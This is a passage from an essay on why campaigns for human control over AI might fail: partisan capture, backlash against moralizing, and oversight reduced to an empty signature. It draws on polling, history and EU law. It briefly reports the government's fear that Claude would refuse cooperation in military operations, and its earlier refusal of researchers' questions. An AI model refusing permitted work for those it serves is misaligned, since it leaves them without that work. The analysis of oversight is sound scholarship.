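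Neither side argued that machines should be in charge. The government said it feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people might die as a result. The appeals court found this fear reasonable, noting that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. A Republican who agrees with the court can say that he supports human control too, because he wants officers who answer to an elected president, not an unelected company, to decide how weapons are used. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, published on a conservative website, similarly treats the ruling as being about whether the military must rely on a supplier whose restrictions could get in its way.

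Anthropic was asking for something close to human approval of each lethal decision, while the government was appealing to self-government. "Human control" can describe both, so opposing parties could each claim the phrase. That might protect it, since no politician wants to be against human control. But the phrase would then mean something different to each party, and legislators who backed a bill containing it would have agreed to different things.

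There is little sign that Americans thought of "human control" as a Democratic phrase by the autumn. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, which The Washington Times reported in May, Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic were one point apart. OpenAI's gap had grown from one point in 2024 to 12, with Republicans more favourable. If Trump's order had made Anthropic a partisan symbol, its gap should have been wide too. In the AP-NORC poll in September, after the California ruling, majorities in both parties still supported human control.

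This evidence is limited because Anthropic was new to the reputation poll in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare with, and because people can rate a company without knowing whom it is suing. The courts also gave the public different accounts of the dispute. Lin found that the government had punished a company for its opinions, the sort of act that makes partisans take sides. The appeals court found that the government's order had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy and followed from a contract term that the company wouldn't accept. Voters who hear the second account may see the case as a dull commercial dispute.

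Morning Consult asked its question about lethal force six days before Hegseth acted, so asking it again in the same words would show whether Republicans have moved away from 81%.

### What data centres did to the midterms

Voters don't always follow their leaders. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Trump promoted data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, and said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should do without one. Yet in an August survey, 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In the Annenberg centre's surveys, Republican opposition rose from 39% to 54% between spring and summer, faster than Democratic opposition. Many Republican candidates kept their distance from the president on the issue.

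People can hear a data centre and read their electricity bill, so they rely less on politicians' opinions about data centres. Few will ever see how a hospital assigns its last bed, so people will probably rely more on their leaders' opinions about human control, and the midterms changed what those leaders have to gain.

Democrats won control of Congress, and voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed the centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link held when the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but it can't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites exit polls showing that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted Republican.

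The survey's researchers think Democrats now have an electoral reason to put AI regulation on their agenda in the new Congress. Doing so would give the advocate powerful allies, but it could also start to make human control a Democratic cause, even if no one intends that. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the election. Fox News (2026) found in April that voters preferred Democrats to handle it by 51% to 46%, a gap within the margin of error. In September, about four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party with it.

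The danger is greatest if Democrats sell human control as part of a package. In June Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, complained that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" were settling AI's future "with no democratic input". *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (Cervantes, 2026) quotes him in connection with a proposal to give the public half of the largest American AI companies. Many Republicans could accept his point about self-government but would never vote for public ownership. If one bill contains both, a Republican who wants doctors rather than AI to assign hospital beds has to vote against it, and then defend that vote to his constituents.

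### Churches, soldiers and unions

Advocates can reply that one party will struggle to claim a value that people respected by both parties already defend. Pope Leo XIV leads a church with members in both parties. An officer who insists on personally giving the order to fire is unlikely to sound like a progressive activist, and so is a truck driver who worries about driverless trucks. AP-NORC found that protecting workers from AI was about as popular as human control, and that majorities of both parties wanted that protection.

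Kahan's experiment gives this reply some support, because people divided less over the vaccine when the experts took unexpected sides. The vote on the moratorium supports it too, since Republican senators probably found it easier to oppose the moratorium when 17 governors of their own party had done so.

But people associate the messengers with parties too. Many Republicans will assume a union leader is a Democrat, and many Democrats will be suspicious of a general. If the unions join first and the generals never do, the campaign will look just as partisan as if it had no allies. A respected institution can also lose its standing with one side by taking a position in a political dispute. When a pope condemns a weapon that a president has just ordered, some Catholics who voted for the president may think less of the pope.

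People who share a value can also disagree about how to act on it. In a May poll, six in ten Democrats said the United States should work with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act on its own (Fox News, 2026). A treaty against autonomous weapons could therefore split the parties even though equal shares of each want a human to make the decision. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, so an American campaigner who cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as a model may please Democrats but lose many Republicans.

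People outside the United States also broadly agree about AI, but national totals can hide party divisions there too. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation necessary. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues found that fully autonomous weapons were the least popular military use of AI in every country. Capture by one party could do more damage in countries with many parties. If a Green party with 12% of the vote became the only party identified with human control, the value could lose far more than half its supporters. But these countries often have coalition governments, and a small party can demand one protected rule as a condition of joining.

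### The gap to watch

To detect partisan capture, an advocate should watch the gap between the parties on human control itself, rather than total support for it. She can't learn much from the questions journalists like best, such as the speed of AI or the race with China, because party gaps on those may widen for years while both parties still want a person in charge.

An advocate watching for a partisan split would need polls that repeat the same question in the same words, perhaps twice a year, without mentioning a president, a party or a company. A single poll can mislead her, because with about 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, a five-point gap could be chance, and weighting the sample adds to the uncertainty. A gap of more than ten points that is still there six months later would be a real warning.

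She could also split the sample to find out whether the gap is about the wording or the value. Half the respondents would say whether AI should "stay under human control". The other half would say whether a person should be able to overrule, and if necessary stop, the software that assigns hospital beds. If Republican support falls only in the first half, the phrase has become associated with one party, and the advocate can find another. If it falls in both, Republicans are giving up the value.

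## When moral pressure turns people against the cause

The campaign for human control over AI could be failing even while polls show no gap between the parties on the issue, because Democrats and Republicans can both come to resent the people who run the campaign.

Suppose the doctor takes her campaign beyond the hospital. A nurse who drafts her notes with a chatbot hears that people who let machines think for them are giving up their humanity, and she feels accused. A patients' group that has supported the doctor suggests letting software assign beds in small hospitals at night, and other campaigners call the group traitors. The companies that sell the software run advertisements against legislators who side with her. The doctor might win back the nurse by changing her tone and the patients' group by accepting exceptions, but neither change would do much to placate the companies.

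### Users who feel accused

Vegetarians can make other people feel judged just by ordering dinner. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 students who ate meat for three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Almost half gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". On a seven-point scale of morality, the students rated vegetarians only 0.32 points higher than meat-eaters, but they expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.89 points higher. The bigger the gap a student expected, the more negative the words tended to be.

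In a second experiment with 255 students, the researchers varied the order of the questions. Some students rated vegetarians straight away, while others first had to say how vegetarians would judge them. Nobody had accused the second group of anything, but imagining the accusation was enough to make their ratings slightly worse, at 3.79 against 3.62 on a scale where 7 was the worst.

Meat-eaters probably overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, meat-eaters thought vegetarians would rate their morality at −1.14 on a scale from −3 to 3, but the vegetarians' average rating was only −0.33. AI users may therefore feel criticised even by an advocate who is careful never to criticise them.

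Many of those users agree with her. The Rutgers figures imply that at least 62% of Americans have used a major AI tool but wouldn't let AI decide by itself who gets parole. If the campaign sounds like an attack on using AI, it will insult most of its supporters.

The comparison with vegetarians is imperfect, because a vegetarian gives up something that most people enjoy, whereas the doctor may use a chatbot every day and object only to software that assigns beds. She has less reason to look down on the nurse, and the nurse has less reason to think she does. But if the campaign recruits people who think all use of AI is wrong, it will look much more like vegetarianism. Some researchers already find such people tiresome. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht complains in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026)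 that "otherwise smart people lose their minds" when someone praises AI.

People can dislike a messenger and still accept the message. In the second experiment, the students who rated vegetarians worse also defended meat-eating slightly less, averaging 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.15 for the other students. Minson and Monin suggest that once these students had put vegetarians down, they felt less need to defend themselves. They hadn't predicted this result and call for more research, since the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the nurse could still agree that a doctor should assign the bed while wanting nothing to do with the doctor who says so.

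### When compromise counts as betrayal

The patients' group poses a different problem, because it never disliked the doctor. It wanted a deal, and her other supporters would not accept one.

People become less willing to compromise on an issue once they see it as a matter of right and wrong. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*, the political scientist Timothy Ryan found that the best predictors of refusing compromise were how extreme a person's position was and whether they connected it with fundamental moral principles. How important they thought the issue was predicted refusal much less well. People who saw an issue in moral terms also gave up material gains and punished politicians who compromised, on economic issues as well as others.

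*Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, 2020) found that people with stronger moral convictions bargained more aggressively. The work draws on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and both get nothing if the other refuses, so an aggressive bargainer risks losing everything for a better share. The finding is a correlation and doesn't prove that moralizing an issue makes people bargain harder. It does fit the way activists in Tetlock's experiments judged a politician who failed to object to a taboo trade-off.

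Ryan, Delton and DeScioli (2019), in *The shutdown took so long to end*, blame moral outrage for the length of the partial American government shutdown that ended in January 2019. The shutdown began as a dispute over money for a border wall with Mexico, and it probably cost the economy far more than the amount in dispute. Politicians have moral convictions of their own, and they also fear that citizens will judge them for giving way.

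Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Forty support a law that requires a doctor's approval for every intensive-care bed, and another 15 would support it if it exempted small hospitals. With the exemption, the law passes with 55 votes. If the 40 reject the exemption and accuse the 15 of betraying human dignity, the law fails, and the 15 may remember the accusation when the next bill comes up.

Advocates want supporters to be this stubborn when a supplier offers a trade. But supporters who have learned to despise anyone who considers a trade can't easily stop when that person is an ally. Before the first offer arrives, the campaign would need to tell them which parts of the rule are negotiable.

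### How Prohibition lost its moderates

The United States wrote an absolute moral rule into its constitution and later removed it. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in January 1919, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" from January 1920, but didn't define which drinks were intoxicating. Many supporters had whiskey and saloons in mind and expected to keep their beer and light wine.

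Congress disappointed them in October 1919 by passing the Volstead Act, which set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. That ruled out ordinary beer and wine as well as whiskey, with a few exceptions such as wine for religious services. During the 1920s trade unions and others asked Congress to allow weak beer, but the leading prohibitionists refused. They had little reason to worry, since repeal would need the approval of three-quarters of the states. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, a senator who had sponsored the amendment, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

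The states repealed Prohibition in December 1933. By then the prohibitionists had lost some prominent allies. Pauline Sabin, a Republican who had at first favoured Prohibition, founded a women's organisation in 1929 to fight it. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who didn't drink and had given money to the Anti-Saloon League, came out for repeal in 1932. The crime and contempt for the law that Prohibition had brought troubled them both, so they might have left regardless of what the prohibitionists said about beer.

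Scholars disagree about what the movement was for and why it lost. In *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued that Prohibition was largely about status. Native-born, middle-class Protestants wanted the law to show that America honoured their sober way of life above that of Catholic immigrants in the cities. He also noticed that earlier reformers had tended to pity the drinker and hoped to win him over, while later ones saw him as an enemy whom the law had to control. On this account, a Catholic bricklayer could resent Prohibition even if he could easily get a beer, for much the same reason that the nurse resents the doctor's campaign.

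In *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, the historian Jack Blocker (2006) gives a more practical explanation. After trying milder measures for a century, campaigners concluded that a national ban was the most promising option. The ban did reduce drinking, and it kept its political support until the Great Depression changed voters' priorities. Blocker attributes repeal more to the Depression than to the ban itself, though he accepts that the Volstead Act went further than many Americans had expected.

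An advocate should worry most about making AI users feel like a lower class of person if Gusfield is right, and about the next recession if Blocker is, because a hospital that is laying off nurses will find it hard to defend paying doctors for work that software could do. Both explanations can be partly true. Either way, because the prohibitionists refused to allow beer, a voter who wanted it in 1932 had to support repeal of the whole amendment. Nobody can know whether a ban on spirits alone would have survived the Depression.

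Prohibition lasted almost 14 years. An ordinary rule, with the illustrative 5% annual failure rate used earlier, would have about an even chance of lasting that long. One case can't establish a rate, but this one should make advocates doubt that moral fervour and a constitutional amendment are enough to make a rule durable.

### The industry's money in the 2026 midterms

Rich businessmen paid for much of the campaign against Prohibition. AI companies and their investors have also begun to spend heavily on politics through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

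The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It favors light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

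Leading the Future was formed to fight ordinary regulation, not in response to anyone calling human control sacred, so its spending isn't quite backlash. Advocates can't expect gentler language to stop the industry from spending. Sacred language may still affect how companies spend, since a company with no hope of an exemption has less reason to lobby for one and more reason to spend on elections.

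The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's most prominent victory didn't send an opponent of regulation to Congress.

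Both sides could claim success in November. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won, and Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won, with two races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows how much this can matter. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

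The AI networks mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. Less than a week before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races. The industry's largest expenditure in a competitive race came late, when two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

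Graham might have lost even without any industry money, since Democrats did well across the country. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes them winning in places that had seemed out of reach. Most Republicans whom Public First's side backed also lost, so voters weren't simply rewarding candidates who wanted stricter rules.

Moral pressure on the donors may have had a clearer effect. NDTV Profit reports that after the Bores race, OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October. Advocates can hardly count on this, but it suggests that outrage sometimes makes it harder for individuals to oppose a cause, even when their companies have plenty of money.

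The industry doesn't need to win many elections, because stopping a law in Congress is easier than passing one. A federal law has to get through both houses and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. A few dozen grateful legislators may be enough to block or weaken a bill. But if a rule on human control became law, the same obstacles would protect it, and the industry would need 60 Senate votes to repeal it. Allies who can bargain may therefore matter much more to advocates while the bill is in Congress than after it passes.

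### Coercion and violence

Campaigns seek moral conviction partly because it makes people more willing to act. *Social movements and collective behavior* cites an analysis of 36 studies, with 24,708 participants, in which moral conviction or a sense of obligation correlated with taking part in protests at 0.36.

Some people with strong convictions also become more willing to accept force. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), a review of psychology and neuroscience research, concludes that conviction can encourage dogmatism, intolerance and punishment, including vigilantism and violence. Most of the evidence is about what people approve of rather than what they do.

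In *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests*, Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues found that during the 2015 Baltimore protests, more moral language on social media predicted more arrests in the following hours, though arrests also depend on police decisions. In experiments, people were more willing to endorse violence at a protest when they saw its cause as moral, especially if they believed others shared their view. The researchers think moralization alone is not always enough to produce violence.

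A campaign should therefore be careful about one of its favourite claims, that eight in ten Americans agree with its supporters. The claim is true of human control and helps to persuade legislators, but it may also lead the angriest supporters to think the public would approve of whatever they did.

The brain research adds less than its conclusions suggest. In *The Dark Side of Morality*, Workman, Yoder and Decety (2020) showed 32 American liberals photographs of violent protests, told them which cause each protest served, and scanned their brains while they rated how appropriate the violence was. Moral conviction about a cause was associated with activity in a brain region that helps assign value, and the researchers infer that conviction can override a natural aversion to harming others. The result is weak evidence about people in general because the study had so few participants, all from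 one side of politics. It also provides no evidence about who would become violent.

*Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* reports that in a nationally representative American survey, fewer than 4% of any party group thought political violence was usually or always justified. A campaign for human control would probably not change that figure much, but even a few people could threaten a hospital manager.

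Threatening him would be wrong even if it saved the doctor's rule, and it probably wouldn't save it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. The doctor would also find it harder to argue that life-and-death decisions need human judgement if her supporters were frightening the people who make them.

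### When an extreme group helps a moderate one

Extreme protest can also increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Everyone read about two groups. The researchers varied the first group's demands and its tactics, which were either peaceful or included damage to property. The second group was moderate, and its description never changed.

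| Support for the moderate group | Other group peaceful | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, seven-point scale | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate, 100-point scale | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. The effect was small and about the same for Republicans and Democrats. The extreme group itself lost support.

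Radical tactics made the moderate group more popular, but radical demands, such as ending all use of animals for food, did not. Such demands did make the radical group itself much less popular, with support of 2.53 on the seven-point scale against 4.46 for a group that wanted better conditions on farms. An advocate who hopes that someone else's call to ban all AI will make her own rule look sensible would therefore benefit only if the other group used radical tactics, which she ought to condemn.

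The experiments also favoured the moderates in ways that real life may not. Participants read about two separately named groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easier to notice. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents could cancel or even reverse the effect by persuading the public that the two groups are the same. A software supplier would certainly try this, and the doctor's supporters would make it easier if they had already driven out everyone willing to compromise, because no separate moderate group would be left.

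Results were less consistent in a later pair of experiments. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain an invented article about a protest over university catering, and gave 455 Americans one about a protest over fracking. An extreme group raised support for the moderates in Britain, but in the United States it mainly lowered support for the extremists.

Simpson and colleagues also asked about wider goals, such as eating less meat and supporting climate policies, and found that radical tactics made no difference to the answers, even where moderates gained support. An organisation campaigning for human control might attract members this way without persuading anyone else that a doctor should assign the bed.

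### Support for the rule without its supporters

People can separate a cause from those who promote it, so an advocate who only measures support for human control may notice backlash too late. She should also ask whether people would publicly associate with her campaign. In their climate experiment, Simpson and colleagues asked participants whether they would attend an event or sign a petition that a particular group had organised, and a pollster could easily ask the same questions.

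Suppose that in spring 80% of people want a doctor to assign the last bed and 40% would sign the campaign's petition. By autumn, 80% still want a doctor to decide, but only 25% would sign. The doctor could truthfully tell reporters that her cause is as popular as ever, but she would have fewer people to write to legislators or turn up at a hearing, and a politician who voted against her would have less to fear.

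Some of those people may just have lost interest. To find out, the pollster could show half the respondents an identical petition from a patients' association unconnected to the campaign. If 40% would sign that one, people still care who assigns the bed but want to avoid the campaigners.

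## When the rule protects a human signature and not human influence

A campaign could avoid partisan capture and backlash, get its rule into law, and still fail to protect human influence over decisions. Suppose the triage supplier stops asking for the doctor's authority and instead offers the hospital a new version that ranks the patients and waits for her to press "confirm". The doctor can hardly object, since a human now approves every bed. But the hospital bought the software to save time, so it gives her more wards to cover, and within a year she is confirming each ranking in a few seconds.

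The hospital then has nominal control, the outward form of human authority, whether or not it affects outcomes. It may have lost effective control, which is people's actual ability to understand, change, stop or replace what an AI system does.

Emptying a rule in this way is also a failure. Suppose reverence cuts the chance that someone abolishes the signature to 1% a year, while the chance that it loses all effect stays at 4% a year. After 20 years, there is an 82% chance that the hospital still requires the signature, made up of a 36% chance that the signature still has an effect and a 46% chance that it has none. These rates are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show how a campaign could make the requirement last and still mostly preserve a formality.

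### Why people revere what they can see

A missing signature obviously breaks the rule, but lost influence is harder to detect. To find out whether the doctor influenced a decision, somebody would have to know what the software would have done without her, whether she noticed its mistakes, and whether her objections prevailed. A manager can cut her reading time from ten minutes to one without visibly breaking any rule.

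The economist Robin Hanson has a theory of why people treat sacred things this way. *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same* (Hanson, 2023) lists 68 reported features of how people treat sacred things and explains most of them with two hypotheses. The first, from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, is that sacred things bind a group together through a shared view of them. The second is that people keep the view shared by looking at sacred things as if from a distance, even when those things are close. A patient who thinks about her own side effects and a healthy neighbour who doesn't will disagree about her treatment, but they can easily agree that medicine is wonderful.

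*Sacred values of future AIs*, an online essay about whether AI systems might come to hold sacred values, reproduces an earlier version of Hanson's list. One entry is that, for sacred things, "inputs count more than outputs" as long as your heart is right. In the essay's example, charity, the donor's warm feeling matters more than whether the donation helped anyone. Other entries are that people prefer definite rules to goals that can be partly met, and that ordinary objects become sacred through contact with a sacred idea, as a love letter does.

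A signature fits this description well. It is definite, it is a physical trace of human authority, and it shows that somebody made an effort but not what the effort achieved. Hanson also observes in *Beware Sacred Cows* that people think appearances are misleading less often for sacred things than for ordinary ones. If he is right, people who revere the signature will be slow to suspect that there is no human influence behind it.

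Hanson's list consists of observations rather than experimental results, and his favourite example has other explanations. He thinks Americans spend 18% of their national income on medicine, without checking whether the marginal treatments help, because they hold medicine sacred. But American patients also rarely know the price of a treatment beforehand, and few could judge its value if they did. Religious rituals also fit his theory poorly, because they are full of exact physical details that people can follow only up close. An advocate can accept the observation about inputs and outputs while doubting Hanson's explanation.

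Readers of the essay disagreed about whether reverence does more harm than good. One argued that if democracy weren't sacred, nearly every elected government would find strong reasons to take control directly, and that teachers who didn't revere education would do much less work for much more money. Another replied that societies are better at achieving things they value without holding them sacred, and would improve democracy if they treated it as an engineering problem. Someone objected that the Russian tsar had treated it that way when he rigged the elections to the Duma, the parliament, and packed it with his allies.

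Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different things. Reverence could be why people hold elections at all, even if it does little to make them fair. The tsar's case shows the danger, since Russia still had a parliament. Reverence for human control could likewise keep a doctor signing for 50 years without giving her time to read what she signs.

### A gesture that eases the conscience

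People may also accept a human signature that carries no influence because it makes them feel better. Tetlock and colleagues found that students were willing to volunteer against the sale of adoption rights, and they explain this as moral cleansing, an act that shows a person is still loyal to the value. Such an act can show loyalty without undoing the breach.

If the act relieves her discomfort, it may also reduce the pressure to do anything more. The nurses at the hospital might feel uneasy about the triage software until the director adds a line to every form stating that a physician has reviewed the decision. The director may be sincere, since the line may make him feel better too. The researchers proposed this relief as part of their explanation, but they didn't measure how the students felt afterwards.

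Symbolic acts can also lead to real change. Adenauer's half-hearted statement in 1951 came before large payments to Israel. But Israel had demands ready and a government to press them. Once the new line appears on the form, the nurses have nobody whose job is to ask how long the physician spent.

### Three centuries of royal assent

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided the British system into dignified parts, such as the monarchy, which win people's reverence, and efficient parts, such as the cabinet, which do the governing. He thought the monarchy was useful because he believed that many people obeyed the cabinet only because they revered the Queen.

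No bill becomes an Act of Parliament without royal assent. The last monarch to refuse it was Queen Anne, who in March 1708 rejected a bill to arm a militia in Scotland. Her ministers advised her to refuse because they feared that the militia might join a French-backed invasion, so even then she was not overruling her government. In Victoria's reign, Bagehot wrote that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her.

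Royal assent stopped working as a check on Parliament long ago, though judged by compliance it is one of the most durable rules in the world. It probably survived because it stopped being a check, since a monarch who kept vetoing popular laws in the twentieth century would soon have lost the veto or the throne. A software supplier likewise has little reason to fight a rule requiring a human signature if the signature never gets in his way. So when an advocate finds that a rule about human control has lasted for years without opposition, she should ask whether it still constrains anyone.

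The monarch may still have influence, even though none has refused assent in three centuries. Bagehot credited the Queen with the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, and prime ministers still meet the King in private. Ministers must also ask for his consent before Parliament passes certain bills that affect the Crown's interests. Someone who counted only refusals would miss any changes that ministers made beforehand to please him.

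### A king with one order left to give

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 armed civil guards stormed the lower house of the Spanish parliament while it was voting on a new prime minister. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. The 1978 constitution named King Juan Carlos supreme commander of the armed forces, but his role was largely ceremonial. His official acts normally needed a minister's countersignature, and the cabinet was among the hostages that evening.

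The king telephoned regional commanders and told them to stay loyal. Shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in military uniform and said the Crown would not tolerate the use of force against democracy. The tanks withdrew from Valencia, and Tejero surrendered around midday. An advocate can fairly cite this as evidence that a formality that seems empty for years may still carry real power.

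But the king's power came from more than his formal role. Franco had chosen Juan Carlos as his successor, and the king had trained at the military academies and had held real power until a few years earlier. Many officers would obey him out of habit or personal loyalty. His grandson might not have the same success. Historians still argue about whether the plotters had any reason to expect the king's support, and others also resisted them that night.

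The king helped defeat the coup by using a power of correction. He ordered people to stop, and they were willing to obey him. His routine job of signing laws played no part. The doctor at the hospital could have a similar reserve power even if she normally confirms every ranking, but a clerk who can only accept has none, however long his office has existed. To use her power when the software fails, the doctor would need the authority to switch it off, staff who would follow her instructions, and colleagues who remembered how to assign beds without it. The hospital could test this by switching the software off for an afternoon each year.

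### What 41 policies asked people to do

Many governments already require a person to be involved when software is used to make decisions about citizens. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents of this kind. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone. Fourteen stressed that officials must be free to overrule the software. Seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined the term precisely.

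He concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". Freedom to overrule the software doesn't help much if officials rarely know when to use it. Many studies have found automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine and check less, and it persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. Police in London, for example, judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining the software's reasoning can make people trust its wrong answers more.

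American judges often fail in the opposite way. They regularly overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, usually to keep him in jail, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Green's evidence therefore covers two problems: reviewers who change nothing and reviewers who make outcomes worse. Only the London police had lost influence to a machine, since the judges have plenty of effective control. An advocate who values human control for its own sake might tolerate the judges' mistakes, but a hospital that wants to save patients can't tolerate either problem.

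Some of the evidence is encouraging. An evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Much of the research concerns tools that predict a single number, such as a risk of arrest, and reviewers may do better or worse with current AI systems that write out their reasoning at length. Still, Green shows that legislators should not assume oversight works simply because the law requires it.

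Green's other objection should trouble an advocate more. A requirement for human oversight can lead officials to adopt software they would otherwise have thought too unreliable, because they believe someone will catch its mistakes. Wisconsin's supreme court, for instance, worried about errors and bias in a risk score, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. Making the signature sacred could therefore speed up the automation that the campaign opposes. Green would instead make agencies publish evidence that a tool and its human oversight both work, and get public approval before using them. The main safeguard would then be public control of the system rather than a clerk's approval of each case.

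### The nearest person takes the blame

An empty signature can also harm the person who signs. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the people who built it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators, misled by the other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they hadn't designed the control room, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters that set off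 the accident.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

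Treating the signature as sacred could make this worse. People want to punish those who treat a sacred value lightly, and a doctor who signs without reading seems to have done that. If a patient dies because of a bad ranking, the public will see the doctor's name on the form but not the staffing plan that gave her twelve seconds to read it. A director who understands this may strongly defend the signature, because it protects him from blame and never interferes with his plans.

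### Judges who look past the signature

A law can be based on how much influence a person had, instead of whether someone was present. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman turned down by a lender after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score and erase some of her data. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, kept the factors and their weights secret, and said its business partners made the actual decisions.

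Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. If only the lender had counted as making the decision, this protection would have had a gap. SCHUFA, which calculated the credit score, would not have had to explain it because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could not have explained how the score was calculated.

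The court rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to National Law Review, it held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering, carrying out or ending a contract. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

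By the same reasoning, a triage supplier might not escape the rule just because a doctor confirms whatever the software recommends. That is encouraging for advocates, but someone would first have to prove how strongly the doctor relied on the software. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018 and waited more than five years for this ruling, which is longer than a patient who needs a bed can wait.

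European guidance also says that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes this guidance and acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in EDPS (2025) that human oversight can lead both the organisation using a system and the people it affects to assume wrongly that the system will always perform reliably.

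Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to describing effective control. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as many medical devices.

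Even then, a hospital could train the doctor, give her a stop button and a manual, and never find out whether she catches the AI's mistakes. Article 14 covers what she is able to do, but a hospital with too few doctors may leave her no time to do it.

### Two outcomes a day

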